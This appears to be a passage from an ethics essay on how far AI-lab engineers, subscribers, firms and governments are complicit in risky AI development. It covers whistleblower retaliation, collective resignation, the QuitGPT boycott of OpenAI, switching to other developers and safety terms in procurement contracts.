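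Studies give widely different rates of retaliation against whistleblowers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed to have been fired, to have quit under duress or to have had significantly different duties afterwards. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. Both figures rely on whistleblowers' own accounts, and the Board's survey included many complaints about matters much smaller than corporate fraud. An engineer who publicly accuses his laboratory of endangering the world probably faces a risk closer to the higher figure.

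Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The EU directive makes such disputes easier for employees, because once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

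### Leaving together

A laboratory can replace one engineer much more easily than a hundred. Suppose that it can recruit and train 20 engineers a month. If 120 engineers leave one at a time over several years, and each post stays empty for a month, the laboratory loses 120 months of work. If all 120 leave on the same day, it fills 20 posts after one month, another 20 after two, and the last 20 after six:

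20 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 420 months of work

Employees who leave together withhold three and a half times as much work as the same people leaving separately, and the threat alone may be enough to change the company's plans. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman, and he returned within five days. This is the best evidence that AI staff can overrule their company's directors. But they were defending the value of their shares as well as their chief executive, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, whereas a demand to slow down would cost them money.

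Protests by Google's staff have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. In 2024 a much smaller share of staff protested against Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins and kept the contract. Cases like these suggest that protests are more likely to succeed when more staff join, but famous cases are a biased sample, because few people remember the petitions that managers ignored.

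Engineers who want to act together have to find each other first, and each may wait for someone else to begin. A conditional pledge can help, because if 200 engineers each promise to stop work on a training run only when the other 199 have promised the same, nobody has to take the risk alone. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it much less clearly protects those who protest about the dangers of their company's products.

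### When objecting becomes taking part

An engineer who keeps working on a model while he waits for the laboratory to answer his complaint contributes more to it every week, whereas an investor who waits for an answer usually contributes nothing more. The engineer therefore has less excuse for waiting, especially if the laboratory plans to release the model before it replies.

In Lepora and Goodin's terms, his objections are still evidence that he does not share the laboratory's purpose of going ahead regardless of the danger. But they do not make his contribution any smaller, and, like safety research, they can improve the laboratory's reputation.

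Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola see whistleblowing as part of a job, a way for members of an organisation to help it correct itself. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power*, objects that this is too idealistic, because it relies on organisations already being transparent and working well. An engineer can find out whether his organisation is like that by looking at what happened to earlier warnings. If managers have delayed a release because of one, he has a reason to stay and raise the next. If they have thanked people for their warnings but never changed a plan in response, he should expect the same response to his.

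An employee who keeps training models after managers have heard and rejected his objections is taking part knowingly, and his earlier protests do not excuse his later work. He does not have to resign straight away. He can ask for work that makes no model more capable, which would end most of his contribution and keep him close to the people he wants to persuade. If the laboratory refuses that too, staying would mean helping to build what he objects to.

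## Are the people and firms that pay for AI implicated?

A customer who wants no further part in a laboratory's work only has to stop paying, while an engineer has to leave his job or change it. By November 2026 about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and many firms and governments buy AI too. Hardly any customer matters alone, but as a group they matter a great deal, because a laboratory without customers would eventually run out of investors.

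### What a payment does

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its customers covered less than half of the roughly $20.9 billion it spent. Some of their money pays for the computing power used to answer their questions, so only part of it can go towards training. A subscriber who uses the chatbot all day may cost the company more than the $20 she pays, in which case it would save money in the short run if she left.

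The company wants her as a customer anyway, because investors treat revenue as evidence of future profits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that AI laboratories often cite fast revenue growth to justify heavy spending and high valuations. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects current subscriptions and usage over a year, was $50 billion at the end of November. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, 25 times that revenue. At that ratio, a subscription of $240 a year supports $6,000 of the valuation. OpenAI doesn't receive the $6,000, but a higher valuation helps it raise money.

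Customers also influence what laboratories build. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* summarises a working paper by the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao, who studied American card payments to four AI providers. They estimate that the providers kept only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers for a year, and that switching increased around major model releases. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and stalled after the less popular GPT-6.2. If customers leave for whichever laboratory has the best new model, a laboratory that delays a release for safety tests loses money. Subscribers do not intend to penalise such delays, but doing so may well be the main way they add to the race.

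Finally, a developer can use people's conversations to train later models. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and found that nearly all worried about privacy. Whether they tried to protect their data depended on whether they knew the company's training policy, not on how worried they were. Many people may therefore supply data without realising it.

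### Who the customers are

OpenAI's 100 million paying customers are 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, so about 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT without paying. These free users cost the company money, but they also supply conversations, impress investors and see advertisements. ChatGPT's advertising recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, less than $3 a year for each free user. Nobody outside the company can tell whether one more free user speeds up OpenAI's work or slows it down.

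The person who uses a paid service isn't always the one who pays for it. Zou found that 79 per cent of users on paid ChatGPT plans in America had bought the plan themselves, compared with only 28 per cent of those on paid plans for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. If an accountant's employer gives her Copilot, the decision to buy it was the employer's, and it would be harsh to hold her responsible for using it.

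OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that business customers now provide most of the company's revenue, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

| Customer | What it supplies | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Free user | Conversations and an audience for advertisers | Data settings, and which chatbot to use |
| Subscriber | Usually $20 a month, and often conversations | The same, and whether to pay |
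| Firm buying at scale | Up to millions of dollars a year, and an example to other firms | The terms of its contract |
| Government | Large contracts and official approval | Its contracts, its purchasing rules and the law |

### One part in 208 million

Most American households that pay for generative AI spend $20 a month, according to PNC bank figures reported by CBS News. That $240 a year is about one part in 208 million of OpenAI's annualised revenue. An unconfirmed report in September had put that revenue near $70 billion, which would have made the share one part in 290 million. PNC found that the average subscription lasts seven months, so many people pay only about $140 in total.

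A firm that spends $100 million a year with OpenAI provides 1/500 of its revenue, as much as 417,000 subscribers do. OpenAI would hardly notice if one subscriber left, but its executives would probably call the firm if it did.

These fractions do not show how much risk either customer adds. Suppose that a year of OpenAI's revenue raised the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8 million deaths. If each customer answers for a share in proportion to what she pays, the subscriber's share is:

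8 million / 208 million = 0.04 deaths

Few people would accept a one in 26 chance of killing a stranger in return for help with their letters. The firm's share would be 16,000 deaths. So a tiny share of the revenue does not prove a subscriber innocent, because a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be serious.

But the figure of 0.1 percentage points is invented. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, the subscriber's share would be one in 26,000, and if revenue made AI safer, the share would be negative. The calculation also assumes that risk rises steadily with revenue. Kagan would expect an average effect of roughly this kind, while Nefsky thinks one customer's chance of making a difference may be practically zero. A calculation of expected deaths must also include the people whom better medicines might save.

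### Is buying a way of taking part?

*Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, an opinion piece in the Irish Examiner, argues against subscribing because of OpenAI's politics, but the same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk. Laboratories train models to sell access to them, so customers pay for what critics object to. Hunters shoot elephants because people buy ivory, even though each buyer pays for tusks from an elephant that someone else has already killed. Similarly, a subscriber pays for a model that already exists and gives the laboratory a reason to train another.

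Comparing the subscriber to an ivory buyer is unfair to her in one respect. Nobody can get ivory from wild elephants on a commercial scale without killing them, but a chatbot that writes good letters need not endanger anyone. She would be equally happy with one from a laboratory that never took a reckless risk, and she has no aim in common with a laboratory that does.

She also gets something worthwhile. *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, and the paper estimates the total benefit to American users at $172 billion a year. But the median was $11.40, so about half would have given chatbots up for less than the price of a subscription. Stopping could be a real hardship for someone with dyslexia who relies on a chatbot to write to her clients, but the benefits are a weak excuse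 for someone who mostly asks it for recipes and would sacrifice little by stopping.

So a subscriber is at most slightly implicated, and one who has never heard a credible warning is probably not to blame at all. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues likewise gave AI users moderate responsibility at most. Most firms have no more interest in a race than a subscriber does, since they want software for routine work such as processing invoices. But a firm spending $100 million cannot call that sum negligible, and it employs people whose job is to examine suppliers. If they check a laboratory's prices but never ask about its safety record, the firm has chosen to remain ignorant of that record.

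### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, probably the best-known boycott of an AI product, began in late January 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, citing MIT Technology Review, says that dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started it. They objected to the $12.5 million that Brockman and his wife had each given to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump, and to the immigration authorities' use of a tool that runs on an OpenAI model.

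The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI agreed on 28 February to supply the Pentagon. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that Anthropic had just failed to get legal guarantees from the Pentagon that its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

The organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the non-profit group Psst.org. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also want the company to forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They say they are not against AI. None of their demands concerns the pace of development or the testing of new models, so OpenAI could meet them all and continue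 to race its competitors.

The campaign's claims about its size are hard to compare. In February, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported 17,000 signed pledges, while Futurism reported a claim of more than 700,000 supporters. In March the organisers claimed 2.5 million people, some of whom had only shared news of the boycott. They later claimed 4.5 million, but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either figure. At $240 each, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a single firm spending $100 million a year could withdraw about twice as much.

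Independent data show that users reacted sharply to the Pentagon deal, but that the reaction mostly faded. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that Americans removed the app almost four times as often on the day of the deal as on the day before, and that the number using it fell by 13 per cent. Two days later, its worldwide daily audience grew by 3 per cent. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Among those who did not also pay for Claude, 80.4 per cent were still paying for ChatGPT six months later, though the method may miss some cancellations. Inc. Russia reports that the app passed a billion monthly users in May, even as its market share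 fell below half.

OpenAI changed some of its behaviour. It said nothing publicly about the campaign at first, but after the Pentagon deal its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, he also planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans.

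Brockman's later decision matters more for AI risk. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a New York Times report that, after an intense backlash, he will not keep the promise. This nearly meets one of QuitGPT's demands, but the boycott was only part of the backlash, and nobody has shown that it changed his mind.

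Research on other boycotts suggests how a campaign could win concessions while barely affecting sales. The sociologist Brayden King, who studied American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention and when their reputation had already suffered. Boycotts less often cause lasting losses of sales. In 2020 the chief executive of the food company Goya praised Trump, and some customers called for a boycott. Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose because Trump's supporters bought more, then returned to normal within about three weeks.

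QuitGPT fits this pattern because it got a great deal of publicity, and amending a contract or withholding a donation is a small concession. A boycott that demanded slower development would probably need far more cancellations.

### Moving to a more careful developer

American downloads of Claude rose by 51 per cent on the day of OpenAI's deal, and some of the new users had presumably just deleted ChatGPT. If Anthropic is the more careful company, those who switched now contribute to a smaller wrong, and they have rewarded a company for refusing a customer's demand. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's principles may be good for business.

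But customers who switch can spend more. Frommer (2026), in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI*, reports that in March OpenAI's paying customers spent an average of $22 on its services, while Anthropic's spent $63. If each dollar did half as much harm at Anthropic, someone who went from the first average to the second would still add 43 per cent more to the danger, because half of $63 is $31.50. These averages describe different people, though, and a subscriber who moves from one $20 plan to another spends no more than before.

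When customers switch, they can also lead the company they leave to work faster. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI moved resources into coding and business products partly because Claude's coding tool was growing rapidly. Customers who leave over military work may also find that their new supplier does some. A commenter in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, an online discussion of the campaign, notes that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the American government use its models for missile and cyber defence.

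Choosing a more careful developer reduces a customer's complicity only if that developer really is more careful and she doesn't spend much more. She could reduce it further by using an older or smaller model, because she would no longer reward whichever laboratory releases the newest model first.

Giving a reason also helps. When Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, cancelled ChatGPT, OpenAI asked in a survey what could have kept him, and he told the company not to support "the fascist regime". He had also been annoyed by ChatGPT's poor coding. If he had left without giving a reason, OpenAI might have concluded that it needed a better model.

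### What a large customer can demand

Individual subscribers accept an AI lab's standard terms, but firms and governments can often negotiate. Business customers already get better terms on data. For example, OpenAI does not train on their conversations by default, while individual subscribers have to change a setting to opt out of training.

Public buyers have asked for more. In 2024 the Biden administration told federal agencies to require suppliers to report serious incidents involving AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those rules the following year. In Europe, officials and lawyers have written model contract clauses that give public bodies documentation and a right to audit high-risk systems, although the clauses are voluntary. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition of public agencies, founded by the city of San José, has a standard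 form on which suppliers describe their training data and test results.

These terms mostly protect the buyer and the people it uses the system on. They would not stop a laboratory from training a much more dangerous model next year. A firm spending $100 million could ask for the same safety conditions as a cloud company, such as outside tests and prompt incident reports. It could also ask for the right to end its contract without penalty if the laboratory breaks its own safety policy. A laboratory might refuse one such firm, but it would find it harder to refuse ten.

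Large customers can also press AI developers to drop limits on how their systems are used. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic. Anthropic refused, and Trump said he would direct federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately (Euronews, 2026). The government used its buying power to punish a developer for insisting on limits, so public purchasing rules will make AI safer only if the officials who write them want safer AI.

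An individual can sometimes influence a larger buyer she belongs to. QuitGPT's organisers say that one person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. If the university agreed, those 500 people would have withdrawn as much money as 4,000 subscribers would by cancelling.
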